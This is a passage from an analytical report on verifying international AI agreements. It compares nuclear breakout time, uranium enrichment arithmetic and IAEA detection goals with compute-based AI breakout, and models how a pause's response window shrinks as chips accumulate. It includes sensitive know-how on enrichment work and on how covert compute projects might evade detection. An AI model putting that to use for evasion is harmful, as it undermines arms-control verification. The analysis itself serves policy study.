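Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by a blogger who wrote parts of the plan, reports the group's estimate that authorities could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Most are in giant data centres that are hard to hide, and customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC could help trace others. A violator that hid the remaining 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

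Critics question the ten-year timeframe more than the number of chips. In the same forum discussion, one reader asked what would happen if the covert project developed a brain-like design that needed far less computing power than current models. The reply was that such leaps are rare, that people have long tried to copy the brain without success, and that an agreement would not make a breakthrough more likely. That answer is reasonable for any given year, but it gets weaker the longer the agreement has to last. Another critic thought that if an agreement allowed millions of expert-level AI systems, people would lose control of them long before 2040, and a covert project would then hardly matter.

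Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled computing power is another reason to doubt the AI Futures Project's range. Its median is 3 per cent of the world's total, more than twice the top of that range. The two estimates measure different things, since smugglers took several years, left a good deal of evidence and sold to many separate buyers, while the covert project has one year and must avoid clear evidence. Still, the comparison shows that the lower range depends heavily on American officials enforcing the rules better than they have so far. The AI Futures Project describes substantial uncertainty and says its members' intuitions about covert projects differed.

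### The chance of catching a project before it ends

A simple formula links the detection lag to the length of a project. Suppose that outsiders take M months on average to detect a hidden project, and that the chance of detection is the same in every month in which it remains hidden. The chance that they catch it within L months is

P = 1 − exp(−L ÷ M)

If the mean time to detection, M, is 12 months, the chance of detecting a three-month training run before it ends is 22 per cent (1 − exp(−3/12)). If the violator first has to build a data centre and the whole project takes 18 months, the chance rises to 78 per cent. The table gives results for other values.

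| Length of the project | M = 6 months | M = 12 months | M = 24 months | M = 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 39% | 22% | 12% | 8% |
| 9 months | 78% | 53% | 31% | 22% |
| 18 months | 95% | 78% | 53% | 39% |
| 36 months | 99.8% | 95% | 78% | 63% |

Detecting a project in its last week is of little use. If a response needs R months to take effect, the project must be detected at least R months before it ends, so L − R replaces L in the formula. With a response time of six months and an M of 12, the chance of stopping the 18-month project in time is 63 per cent, and the chance of stopping the three-month run is zero.

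The 12 months are an illustration, since no one knows M for AI. The cases above suggest anything from a few hours at a metered site to several years at a hidden one. The formula also assumes that a project is equally easy to detect throughout its life, which is unlikely. Construction brings lorries, builders and orders for cooling equipment, while a finished site may attract little attention. If M is 12 months during 15 months of construction and 36 months during a three-month run, the two exponents add:

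P = 1 − exp(−(15 ÷ 12 + 3 ÷ 36)) = 74 per cent

If a violator had finished building its site before the agreement began, and inspectors missed the site in their first inventory, the violator would face only the second part, with an 8 per cent chance of being caught during the run.

Evidence also tends to arrive in bursts. A defector or a seized ledger can expose a whole network in a day, after years without any evidence. Analysts look harder once they have a first clue, which raises the chance of detection, but that chance falls if the violator notices their interest and stops.

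Some projects are also much harder to find than others, so those still undetected after the early months tend to be the best hidden. The power-meter simulation shows how much this can distort the formula's estimates. Against the most effective disguise, the test caught 44 per cent of runs in the first hour. At a constant detection rate, it would have caught 97 per cent within six hours and practically all of them within a day. It actually caught 75 per cent within six hours and 87 per cent within a day, and it would never have caught most of the rest.

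## Breakout time, from enriched uranium to computing power

The time governments have to detect and stop a violation depends on how long the violator needs to finish. For nuclear weapons, analysts estimate this as breakout time, usually the time a state would need to make enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb. *Iranian Nuclear Breakout*, an explainer from the Washington Institute, an American think tank, gives breakout a broader technical meaning, which is gaining a nuclear weapons capability before diplomatic pressure or military action can stop it. The usual calculation covers only the violator's side, dividing the enrichment work that one bomb requires by the work the state's centrifuges can do in a year.

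### Significant quantities and detection goals

The IAEA defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make a bomb. In the IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary, this is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20 per cent uranium-235) or 8 kilograms of plutonium. Both figures allow for material lost during manufacturing.

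The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) estimates conversion time, the time a state would need to turn each type of nuclear material into metal bomb parts. It assumes that the state has already built the necessary plants, practised with substitute materials and tested the bomb's other components. The IAEA's 2001 glossary sets goals for how soon inspectors should detect the diversion of a significant quantity, and these goals determine how often they visit.

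| Material | Time to make metal bomb parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7 to 10 days | One month |
| Pure compounds of either, such as oxides | 1 to 3 weeks | One month |
| Either material in irradiated fuel | 1 to 3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3 to 12 months | One year |

The goals leave little or no time for a response, since they include no time for governments to assess the evidence and act. If inspectors took the full month to notice that uranium metal was missing, the state could have finished the bomb parts about three weeks earlier, though it would still have to assemble the weapon, which conversion time doesn't include. The agency also accepts that it will miss some diversions. It designs its more thorough accounting checks to detect a missing significant quantity 90 per cent of the time, and its lighter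 ones 20 per cent of the time.

### How the 2015 deal produced a one-year figure

Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU). Centrifuges divide F kilograms of starting material, the feed, into P kilograms of product and T kilograms of waste. The work they do is

SWU = P × V(p) + T × V(t) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x))

Here p, t and f are the shares of uranium-235 in the product, waste and feed. Since no uranium disappears, F = P × (p − t) ÷ (f − t), and T = F − P.

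The Washington Institute published results from a spreadsheet by the physicist Richard Garwin for three kinds of feed, with waste at 0.4 per cent. The table adds a row for uranium enriched to 60 per cent, calculated with the same formula. A bomb's worth is 28 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 per cent, which contains about 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The last column assumes 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges, Iran's first model, each doing 1 SWU a year.

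| Enrichment of the feed | SWU per kilogram of 90 per cent uranium | SWU for one bomb | Uranium needed as feed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.711 per cent (natural) | 170.42 | 4,772 | 8,070 kg | 11.3 months |
| 3.67 per cent | 63.29 | 1,772 | 767 kg | 4.2 months |
| 19.75 per cent | 17.70 | 496 | 130 kg | 36 days |
| 60 per cent | 4.39 | 123 | 42 kg | 9 days |

Most of the work of enriching uranium to weapon grade comes early, because centrifuges have to process a great deal of natural uranium to remove the unwanted isotope. A state with uranium enriched to 3.67 per cent has done 63 per cent of that work, and at 60 per cent enrichment it has done 97 per cent.

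The 2015 deal let Iran run 5,060 IR-1s and keep 300 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to 3.67 per cent. That gas contains about 203 kilograms of uranium, roughly a quarter of what one bomb requires. Enriching it further would yield 7.4 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium for 468 SWU. Iran would have had to make the other 20.6 kilograms from natural uranium, for another 3,511 SWU:

breakout time = (468 + 3,511) ÷ (5,060 × 1) = 0.79 years, or 9.4 months

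A separate Washington Institute analysis put the IR-1's actual performance at between 0.75 and 1 SWU a year. At 0.75 SWU, breakout would take 12.6 months. The official estimate of about a year relied on the machines' observed performance and on the existing arrangement of the cascades, which did not suit the production of highly enriched uranium, according to *3. Uranium*, a chapter of the Belfer Center's guide to the deal. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* calls 1 SWU a reasonable assumption and consistent with one year. The United States could also test its assumptions on its own cascade of IR-1s, according to a press report cited in the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020). The one-year figure was therefore defensible, but it could have been wrong by several months. Some experts outside government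 thought Iran could shorten the time by rearranging its cascades or reinstalling centrifuges from storage.

The one-year breakout time was also a political target. Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020) reports that American negotiators had instructions to seek a breakout time of one year and maintain it for at least a decade. Estimates before the deal ranged from one to three months. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) predicted that the increase would be the main selling point to a sceptical Congress. A year left little time to spare by the standards of the earlier dispute, in which the Security Council took ten and a half months to agree on its first sanctions.

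### How the year became days

The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks* estimated that breakout time had fallen to 3.8 months by late February 2020, with a range of 3.1 to 4.6 months. Iran had begun exceeding the deal's limits less than a year earlier. The Washington Institute later calculated that centrifuges with a combined capacity of 6,000 SWU a year could make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in a month, starting from uranium enriched to nearly 20 per cent.

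With 60 per cent uranium, the same capacity would need about a week. The centrifuges allowed by the deal would need nine days, compared with more than nine months under its stockpile limit. This assumes that the machines work perfectly and that Iran loses no time rearranging them, so the actual time would be longer. But even several times nine days is close to the IAEA's one-month detection goal for this kind of material. JINSA (2022), an American advocacy group, judged that a breakout time below two months could leave the United States and its partners unable to detect a rush to build a bomb and respond effectively.

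Removing the stockpile would help less than it would have in 2015, because Iran's newer centrifuges work faster. Strategic Simplicity's blog post *Coming Up Short* estimates that breakout would take six or seven months even if Iran gave up all its enriched uranium and its installed centrifuges, provided it had replacement machines ready.

### What breakout time leaves out

The usual calculation ends when the state has enough weapon-grade uranium gas. The state would still have to turn the gas into metal, shape the core, assemble the bomb and fit it to a missile or another means of delivery. The Arms Control Association reports that former American officials estimated this work would take Iran about a year, and that an Israeli assessment leaked in 2020 estimated about two years for the whole process. A single untested bomb has little value as a deterrent, so Iran would probably want several,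 which would take more uranium and more time.

These objections show that breakout time is much shorter than the time to a usable arsenal. However, a state can hide a workshop for bomb parts more easily than a large enrichment plant, so the end of enrichment may be the last point at which other governments know how far the state has got. Treating that point as the deadline is cautious, though the Arms Control Association warns that it can also be used to justify a premature military strike. The argument about needing several bombs is much weaker once a state has a large stock of 60 per cent uranium, since each further bomb would take only nine more days of enrichment.

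The calculation also normally assumes that the state uses its declared plants. Inspectors would notice this quickly, so the Belfer Center guide considers it an unlikely choice for Iran. Sneak-out, in which a state uses secret plants, is harder to predict. Defense One's article points out that it would take much longer because the state could not use all its material and machines.

That was a good argument when Iran had only low-enriched uranium, but a stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent weakens it. Suppose Iran moved 42 kilograms of this stock to a hidden hall with 164 of its IR-2m centrifuges, the size of one of the test cascades that the deal made it dismantle. The Washington Institute estimates that each of these machines supplies 3 to 5 SWU a year. Together they would supply the 123 SWU still needed in about two to three months, and inspectors would have to find one small building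 in that time.

Breakout time measures what a state could do, so every country has one. Between May 2019 and June 2020, Iran's fell from about 12 months to between three and six. But Iran told the IAEA about its steps in advance, and the Arms Control Association interpreted them as an attempt to win sanctions relief. Breakout time also can't predict whether other governments will use the time they have. The United States had more than eight years to act in the INF dispute.

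### The same calculation for AI

For AI, the formula for the length of a training run gives the breakout time once an agreement's threshold takes the place of the run's total:

breakout time = FLOP threshold ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP per second per chip × utilisation)

The threshold replaces the significant quantity, and the chips replace the centrifuges. Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip reaches during training. The table assumes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second for each H100, as before.

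| H100 chips | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP, with an algorithm three times as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 290 days | 7.9 years | 96 days |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 10 days |
| 1.5 million | 2 days | 19 days | 15 hours |

An algorithm that needs a third of the computation shortens breakout time as much as tripling the number of chips, but inspectors can't count algorithms as they can chips. The figures for 1.5 million chips are lower limits, because chips spend more time waiting for one another as a cluster grows, and a developer can't do all the steps of training at once.

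A pretrained model resembles partly enriched uranium because most of the work has already been done. A violator that starts with a pretrained model may therefore need much less time than the table suggests.

The table also assumes that the chips are installed and running. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) instead considers a country outside an AI agreement that acquires enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and starts building a data centre. The members might then want to leave the agreement to stay ahead. The fastest planned gigawatt data centre would take 12 months to build, and developers have completed a leading facility in about four. Finke therefore recommends that members give four months' notice before withdrawing, which is shorter than the notice period in most of the 86 international agreements used for comparison.

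A four-month notice period is reasonable if the danger comes from a country that still has to build data centres, but it gives less protection against a member that already has them. If a member with 100,000 chips in working data centres stopped complying on the day it gave notice, it could complete four runs of 10²⁶ FLOP before the notice expired. The other members would have to keep monitoring it throughout the notice period and be ready to respond before the period ended.

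### Where the comparison fails

AI has no agreed significant quantity. The nuclear figure is partly a convention too, but JINSA's use of 20 kilograms of 90 per cent uranium instead of 28 shortens breakout time by less than a third. In the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten surveyed, the highest training limit is a thousand times the lowest, so a violator with 100,000 chips would reach the lowest in 7 hours and the highest in 290 days. The parties would have to agree on which of these levels counts as dangerous before anyone could say whether a response would arrive in time.

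The amount of training may also be a poor measure of the danger. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) argues that laws on advanced AI largely assume that more pretraining produces more capable models, while companies are turning to methods that let a trained model reason for longer as it answers. A training threshold does not count this later computation, even though some of the model's capability comes from it.

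Two of the proposals therefore limit speed as well. Keep the Future Human would cap training at 10²⁷ FLOP and running a model at 10²⁰ FLOP per second. If the speed limit also applied to training computers, the minimum breakout time would be 10²⁷ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁷ seconds, or 116 days. The other proposal has the same training cap and a speed limit of 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, so the minimum would be about three years. These minimums hold only while the violator cannot remove the speed limit or combine several computers.

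The IAEA's glossaries of 2001 and 2022 give the same figures for the dangerous quantity of uranium, but the computing power needed for a dangerous AI capability shrinks as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues estimate that the requirement falls threefold a year on average, though progress can come in jumps. The transformer, for example, cut it by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of average progress. If a capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, then at the average rate it would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP two years from now, and 100,000 chips could reach it in three days instead of 29.

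Parties could lower the threshold to keep up with progress. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes one by Miotti and Wasil under which members would meet in Geneva at least once a year to revise the threshold. If progress is threefold each year, a threshold that was right at one annual meeting would be three times too high by the next. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let the head of its technical body change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the executive council approved it. The United States and China would be the council's first members, and either could refuse to approve the change.

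The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lengthened breakout time mainly by removing capacity. Iran had to put about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges into storage under IAEA monitoring and give up most of its enriched uranium. But an AI agreement that lets declared data centres keep serving customers leaves their capacity in place, and an operator can switch them to a forbidden run by loading different software.

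Governments could make that switch slower. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than inference does. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, a forum post, estimates that with a year's preparation governments could securely remove the fast connections between chips or limit them to 100 kilobits per second. A violator would then have to reconnect its servers before starting a large run, which would take time and might be visible to inspectors. Nobody has measured how long this delay would be. Better methods of training across slow connections would shorten it, and the draft by Scher and colleagues restricts research on such methods partly for that reason.

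Two objections to nuclear breakout time are much weaker for AI. The first is that a state may need a year or more to build a weapon after enriching its uranium, but a trained model needs several weeks of further training and testing at most. The second is that one bomb has limited value, but a developer can run many copies of one model.

### The limits in MIRI's draft treaty

The 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues at MIRI sets three limits on computation and requires any group of connected chips with a capacity above 16 H100e to be in a declared and monitored facility. The table shows how long it would take to reach each limit on the largest unmonitored cluster and on a large declared site. Scher and colleagues assume that chips use less precise arithmetic at half their peak speed, which is about two and a half times the 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second used above.

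| Limit | Rule | 16 H100e, at the draft's speed | 16 H100e, at 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second | 100,000 H100e, at 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Larger runs need prior approval from American and Chinese inspectors | 7.3 days | 18 days | 4 minutes |
| 10²³ FLOP | Ban on larger runs that further train an existing model | 73 days | 6 months | 42 minutes |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban on larger runs of any kind | 2 years | 5 years | 7 hours |

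Scher and colleagues argue that breaking the highest limit with unmonitored chips would be impractical because it would take two years. But by their own assumptions, the owner of 16 chips could reach the limit on further training of existing models in about ten weeks. They estimate that 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have published the weights of many of them, so a violator would have plenty of models to start from.

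The 16-chip line is a compromise. Scher (2025) explained in a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, that an earlier version of the treaty set it at eight chips. A cluster of eight chips would take twice as long to reach each limit as one of 16, but governments would have to find clusters costing $200,000 to $300,000 instead of about $500,000. The published draft leaves open a return to eight.

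A large declared data centre could reach the highest limit within hours. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any site within 12 hours of an international airport, but 100,000 chips could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. Visits alone would therefore not work, and the draft requires continuous monitoring, at first by inspectors with permanent access to the chips. If an inspectorate followed the IAEA's method and set its detection goals by how fast a site could reach the limit, it would need to check a site with 1,000 chips about once a month and one with 10,000 chips every three days. Larger sites would need constant monitoring.

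Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP would violate the draft treaty but would not necessarily be a disaster. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in 2024, used about three times as much computation. Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level they expect to be dangerous, to leave a margin for better algorithms. They define breakout time as the time it takes to build a superintelligence from the first attempt, which nobody can calculate because the amount of computation required is unknown. If the dangerous amount were 10²⁷ FLOP, 100,000 chips would need 290 days to reach it, so an alarm at 10²⁴ would give governments more than nine months to respond. But if better algorithms cut the requirement by two-thirds each year, the dangerous amount would fall to the treaty's limit in a little over six years. The draft's ban on research is meant to prevent this decline.

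Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaving existing chips in use may make breakout time too short. If governments scrapped the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues decided against this because they want people to keep the benefits of current AI, and because they expect that strong verification and the political will to enforce the rules will be enough. The expectation of strong verification has some technical support, but the INF and Iran disputes most often lacked political will.

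The draft would also let the executive council cap yearly production of AI chips, because every chip added for permitted work would shorten a later breakout. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models the same danger during a pause in AI development, when growing computing power lets a secret project reach the frontier sooner.

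## Why the time to respond shrinks during a pause

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a pause between two rival countries, one of them six months ahead. Both stop improving their AI systems but keep adding chips, which they use to serve customers and do safety research. The gap between their systems stays the same, but a country that cheats in the second year has far more computing power than one that cheats on the first day, so it closes the gap faster. Governments that watched only the gap would not notice that they had less time to respond.

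AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) describes a related danger. Under an international agreement, computing power that nobody uses to improve models would pile up like "dry tinder", and progress could be very fast if the agreement collapsed. Gan estimates, in months, how quickly the danger grows. These estimates are for a scenario and are not a forecast of how long a real treaty would last.

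### How long a rival needs to catch up

Gan measures capability on a scale from 0, where AI can automate machine learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader would take 18 months to get from 0 to 1. The pause begins with the leader at 0 and the follower just below.

If the leader stops and the follower does not, the follower catches up in two ways. Its own research adds an amount *a* each month. It also learns from the leader, for example by copying algorithms or training on the output of the leader's models, and this closes a share δ of the remaining gap each month. Gan calls this diffusion. A gap of size G therefore shrinks each month by

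a + δG

Diffusion slows as the gap closes, because the follower has less left to learn. The time until the gap reaches zero is

T = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ, where u = δG₀ ÷ a

G₀ is the gap when the leader stops, and u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at that moment.

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. With a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up, u is about 3.9 and δ about 0.132, so T = ln(4.9) ÷ 0.132 = 12 months. In this case, diffusion supplies about 80 per cent of the follower's initial progress. The share falls from 94 per cent for a four-month lead to 58 per cent for an eight-month one.

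More chips increase *a*, the speed of the follower's own research. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, and that a country needs four times as much of it to do research twice as fast, so *a* doubles every year. After 12 months of the pause, u has halved to about 1.95 and T is 8.2 months. After 24 months, u is about 0.98 and T is 5.1 months.

This shortcut holds *a* constant while the follower catches up. In Gan's full model, research also accelerates during the catch-up, as chips arrive and the follower's models improve. The full model gives catch-up times of 12.0 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two.

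### The deadline for detecting a secret advance

To stay ahead, the leader has to discover the secret advance and restart its own development before the follower overtakes it:

D + ℓ < T(d)

D is the detection delay, ℓ is the implementation delay (the time the leader needs to restart), and T(d) is the catch-up time for an advance that begins in month d of the pause. This is the timeliness test from the beginning of the report, with the catch-up time as the response window. If the pause is due to end before D + ℓ has passed, the remaining length of the pause replaces D + ℓ, because the leader will restart when the pause ends.

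A detection standard that works when the treaty begins can fail later. Suppose inspectors can uncover any secret advance within ten months. If the follower began advancing at the start of the pause, they would find out with at least two months to spare. If it began in month 12, it could overtake the leader more than a month before they found out. If restarting also takes one month, inspectors have 11 months to detect an advance that begins at the start of the pause, 7.6 months for one that begins a year later and 4.7 months for one that begins after two years.

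### Monitoring that deters and that both sides will pay for

Gan then asks whether the two countries would agree to enough monitoring to deter cheating. Gan assumes that each country values survival at 1 and strategic control at a further 4, and expects half of that control if both pause or both develop AI. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one develops AI and 40 per cent if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

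| Outcome for one country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It advances in secret and the rival does not respond in time | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

A country that cheats successfully gains 0.7 compared with complying. If the other side catches it in time and restarts, both are racing again and the cheating country loses 1.5. Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile when the chance of being caught in time reaches 0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 1.5), or 32 per cent, by the formula used earlier for Iklé's argument.

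Let m be the average number of findings a month that monitoring would produce while a country was cheating, and w the response window in months. The chance of a finding within the window is 1 − e^(−mw). It reaches 32 per cent when mw = 0.383, so deterrence requires

m ≥ 0.383 ÷ w

Monitoring also has to be worth its price. Gan sets the cost to each country at 27 × m. A country gains 1.5 from mutual restraint compared with a race, so it will accept at most m = 1.5 ÷ 27 = 0.0556, or one finding every 18 months on average. Deterrence is affordable only if the window is at least

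0.383 ÷ 0.0556 = 6.9 months

In month 18.9, the follower's catch-up time falls to the length of this critical window. After that, the countries could still deter cheating, but the monitoring would cost them more than the agreement is worth.

| Month of the pause | Response window | Average time to a finding that still deters | Payoff from cooperating, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 31 months | 1.64 |
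| 6 | 10.3 months | 27 months | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 19 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months | 0.70, less than the 1.0 from racing |

Deterrence in this sense is weak protection, because at the threshold a country that cheats anyway succeeds 68 per cent of the time. Governments worried about irreversible harm would want much better odds, but in this example they could not get even a 50 per cent chance of catching the violator in time. That would require a window of 12.5 months, and only 12 are available on the first day. At half the monitoring cost, they could keep a 50 per cent chance until about month 22. A 90 per cent chance would still be impossible, because it would require a window of almost 21 months.

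### How the last date moves

The table shows the last month in which both countries would still support the agreement. "Never" means that it fails from the start.

| Change to the example | Last month |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs half as much, restarting takes two months | 25.4 |
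| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do equal safety research under the agreement | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

Each month of delay in restarting AI development makes the window too short about four months sooner. Since the window starts at 12 months and must stay above 6.9, a delay of more than 5.1 months rules out the agreement from the start. The Security Council took about twice that long, ten and a half months, on Iran in 2006. A government can restart its own AI development without anyone's approval, but it may still hesitate, as the United States did for 40 months after publicly accusing Russia of violating the INF Treaty.

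Cheaper monitoring helps most, and the table's figure of 31.8 months understates its effect. The pause in Gan's example lasts 36 months. A follower that began to cheat at month 31.8 could not overtake the leader before the leader's scheduled restart, because the remaining 4.2 months are shorter than the catch-up time.

Equal safety research helps by making cooperation safer and therefore more valuable. Gan estimates that it would cut the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month pause by about a third. In the example, this lowers the risk from 10 to 6.8 per cent and raises the payoff from cooperating to 2.6.

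Rivals have less time to respond when their computing power is evenly matched. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader needs only 4.4 months to catch up, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. At half the monitoring cost, the critical window falls to 3.4 months and the agreement can at least begin.

If the two countries are equal in capability too, whichever cheats is ahead at once. The window then depends on how long a lead has to be before it is decisive. If that is Δ months of full-speed progress, the window in month d is

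w = (1 ÷ γ) × ln[1 + (e^(γΔ) − 1) × e^(−γd)]

where γ is the monthly growth rate of research speed, 0.0578 for a doubling every year. With Δ = 12, the window is 12 months at the start and 7.0 months a year later, and the agreement lasts until month 12.4. If a nine-month lead is decisive, it lasts only until month 5.7, and if six months are enough, it never begins.

The main example makes a more generous assumption about cheating by the leader. It gives the follower 12 months to respond throughout the pause, even though the leader's chips also accumulate. If the response time shrinks too, and the leader needs 12 months of full-speed progress to gain a decisive advantage, the date again falls to month 12.4.

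### How fast computing power is growing

The computing power of leading companies has doubled about every six months, or grown about fourfold a year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. The world's total has grown more slowly, at about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 by an earlier Epoch AI estimate. More recently, Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* put the growth in computing capacity at 2.6-fold over a year. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023.

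The last column below uses the shortcut formula to find when the catch-up time falls to 6.9 months. At Gan's growth rate, the formula gives month 17, about two months earlier than the full model, so it is only a rough guide.

| Measure of growth | Growth per year | Doubling time | Last month, by the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's assumption; OpenAI in 2024 and 2025 | 4-fold | 6 months | 17 |
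| World total since 2022 | 3.3-fold | 7 months | 19 |
| World total, recent year | 2.6-fold | 8.7 months | 24 |
| Chips sold each quarter since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 9 months | 25 |
| Capacity to run AI agents, recent year | 4.6-fold | 5.5 months | 15 |

By the shortcut, the agreement would last seven or eight months longer at the industry's recent growth rates of 2.5-fold and 2.6-fold a year than at Gan's rate, but only about two months longer at the average rate since 2022. But Gan's scenario begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering, so AI agents would do much of the research. Capacity to run them has grown faster than raw computing power, because newer chips are better suited to the work. The six-month assumption therefore lies within the measured range. None of these measurements comes from a pause. During one, companies might buy fewer chips because they could not train better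 models.

Gan's assumption about the follower's own research is harder to defend if the follower is China. In the main example, the follower's research is only 13 per cent as fast as the leader's would be at the same capability. By Gan's square-root rule, the leader could reach that speed with 1.7 per cent of its computing power. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. China's share is about 14 per cent of the American one, which by the same rule would make its research 37 per cent as fast.

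Gan calculates how long the agreement lasts for followers on either side of that figure, keeping their six-month lag and initial speed the same. If the follower's own research is 27 per cent as fast as the leader's, the agreement lasts until month 8.0. At 42 per cent, it lasts until month 2.5. National totals are a crude guide, since most chips do not do frontier research, and Chinese companies may have a smaller share of those that do. But the comparison suggests that an agreement between the United States and China may end before month 18.9.

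### Secret projects and tracked chips

The date is also too early because Gan assumes the follower secretly runs its normal research programme with all its usual computing power. A project on hidden chips would have much less. With a tenth of its usual research computing power, the follower's own research would be about a third as fast, and by the shortcut formula it would need almost 20 months to catch up instead of 12.

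If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, a hidden project's stock could not grow after the agreement began, even as declared data centres added chips, so its catch-up time would stay roughly constant. Chip growth would still help a violator that could divert declared machines to a forbidden run, but inspectors with power meters might discover this within hours or days. The time to respond therefore shrinks most if new chips leak to hidden sites or if nobody monitors what the declared chips are doing.

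Slowing diffusion would also give governments more time. Gan estimates that halving its rate would raise the initial catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months, while slowing the follower's own research by a quarter would raise it to 13.5 months. Better protection of the leader's weights and algorithms could therefore add about as much time as strict limits on chips. Gan does not estimate what either would cost.

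### Payoffs, temporary leads and disputed findings

The values of 1 for survival and 4 for control, and the cost of monitoring, are not based on measurements. Small changes in the stakes greatly change how long the agreement lasts. If the leader expected 55 per cent of the control after a race instead of half, the follower would gain less from cooperating, and the agreement would last only until month 10.8. At 60 per cent, it would last only until month 2.9.

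The risk of catastrophe also affects how long an agreement can last. In Gan's underlying scenario, a race carries an 80 per cent risk of catastrophe and a 36-month pause about 2 per cent, a much wider difference than in the main example. At those odds, the leader would rather let the follower cheat than restart the race, so its threat to restart is not credible. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months, but the agreement then lasts only until month 10.4. If racing carries a much lower risk of 28 per cent, the threat is credible from the first day, but the countries gain so little from cooperation that they stop supporting it almost immediately.

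The game also treats a temporary lead as decisive. If the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out the full 36 months, the follower overtakes the leader's frozen models. But it then has nobody to learn from, and its own research is slow. The leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the top of the scale first, in month 39.6. The follower's temporary lead would matter if it used the lead at once, for example to break into the leader's networks. If only reaching the top first mattered, the follower would gain nothing decisive by cheating, and month 18.9 would have no special meaning.

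Gan's game departs furthest from past experience in its assumption that monitoring produces truthful, public findings. There are no false alarms, and the other country accepts a finding as soon as it appears. Real disputes over evidence would add to the delay. If arguing about a finding took two months and restarting took another two, the agreement would have to end within about the first four months. The leader in the game also makes progress as soon as it restarts, whereas a real developer might need three to nine months to train a better model.

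Gan's model does not predict that countries will cooperate whenever they can afford to. If each expects the other to race, racing remains the best choice for both. The model's monitoring cost also covers only resources, not the military and commercial secrets that Coe and Vaynman think inspections can expose.

These choices affect the shrinking of the window much less than they affect the date. Payoffs and monitoring costs affect how long a window the countries need, but not how quickly the follower catches up. Doubling the full-speed race from 18 to 36 months barely changes the result. The catch-up time after two years is then 5.8 months, and the last date is month 19.1. In every variant Gan tests in which the countries have any window at all, it is shorter after 24 months than at the start. The window shrinks only if the computing power available for cheating keeps growing. If an agreement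 held that computing power constant, inspectors could keep the same detection deadline throughout the pause.

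## Responses agreed in advance

In Gan's model, each month a country needs to restart its own AI development makes the agreement fail about four months sooner. Governments could cut such delays by choosing the response when they write the agreement, before anyone is under suspicion. They did this in the 2015 Iran deal with the snapback clause, which restored United Nations sanctions 30 days after three governments invoked it. The Security Council had needed ten and a half months to agree on its first sanctions against Iran.

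### How snapback reversed the vote

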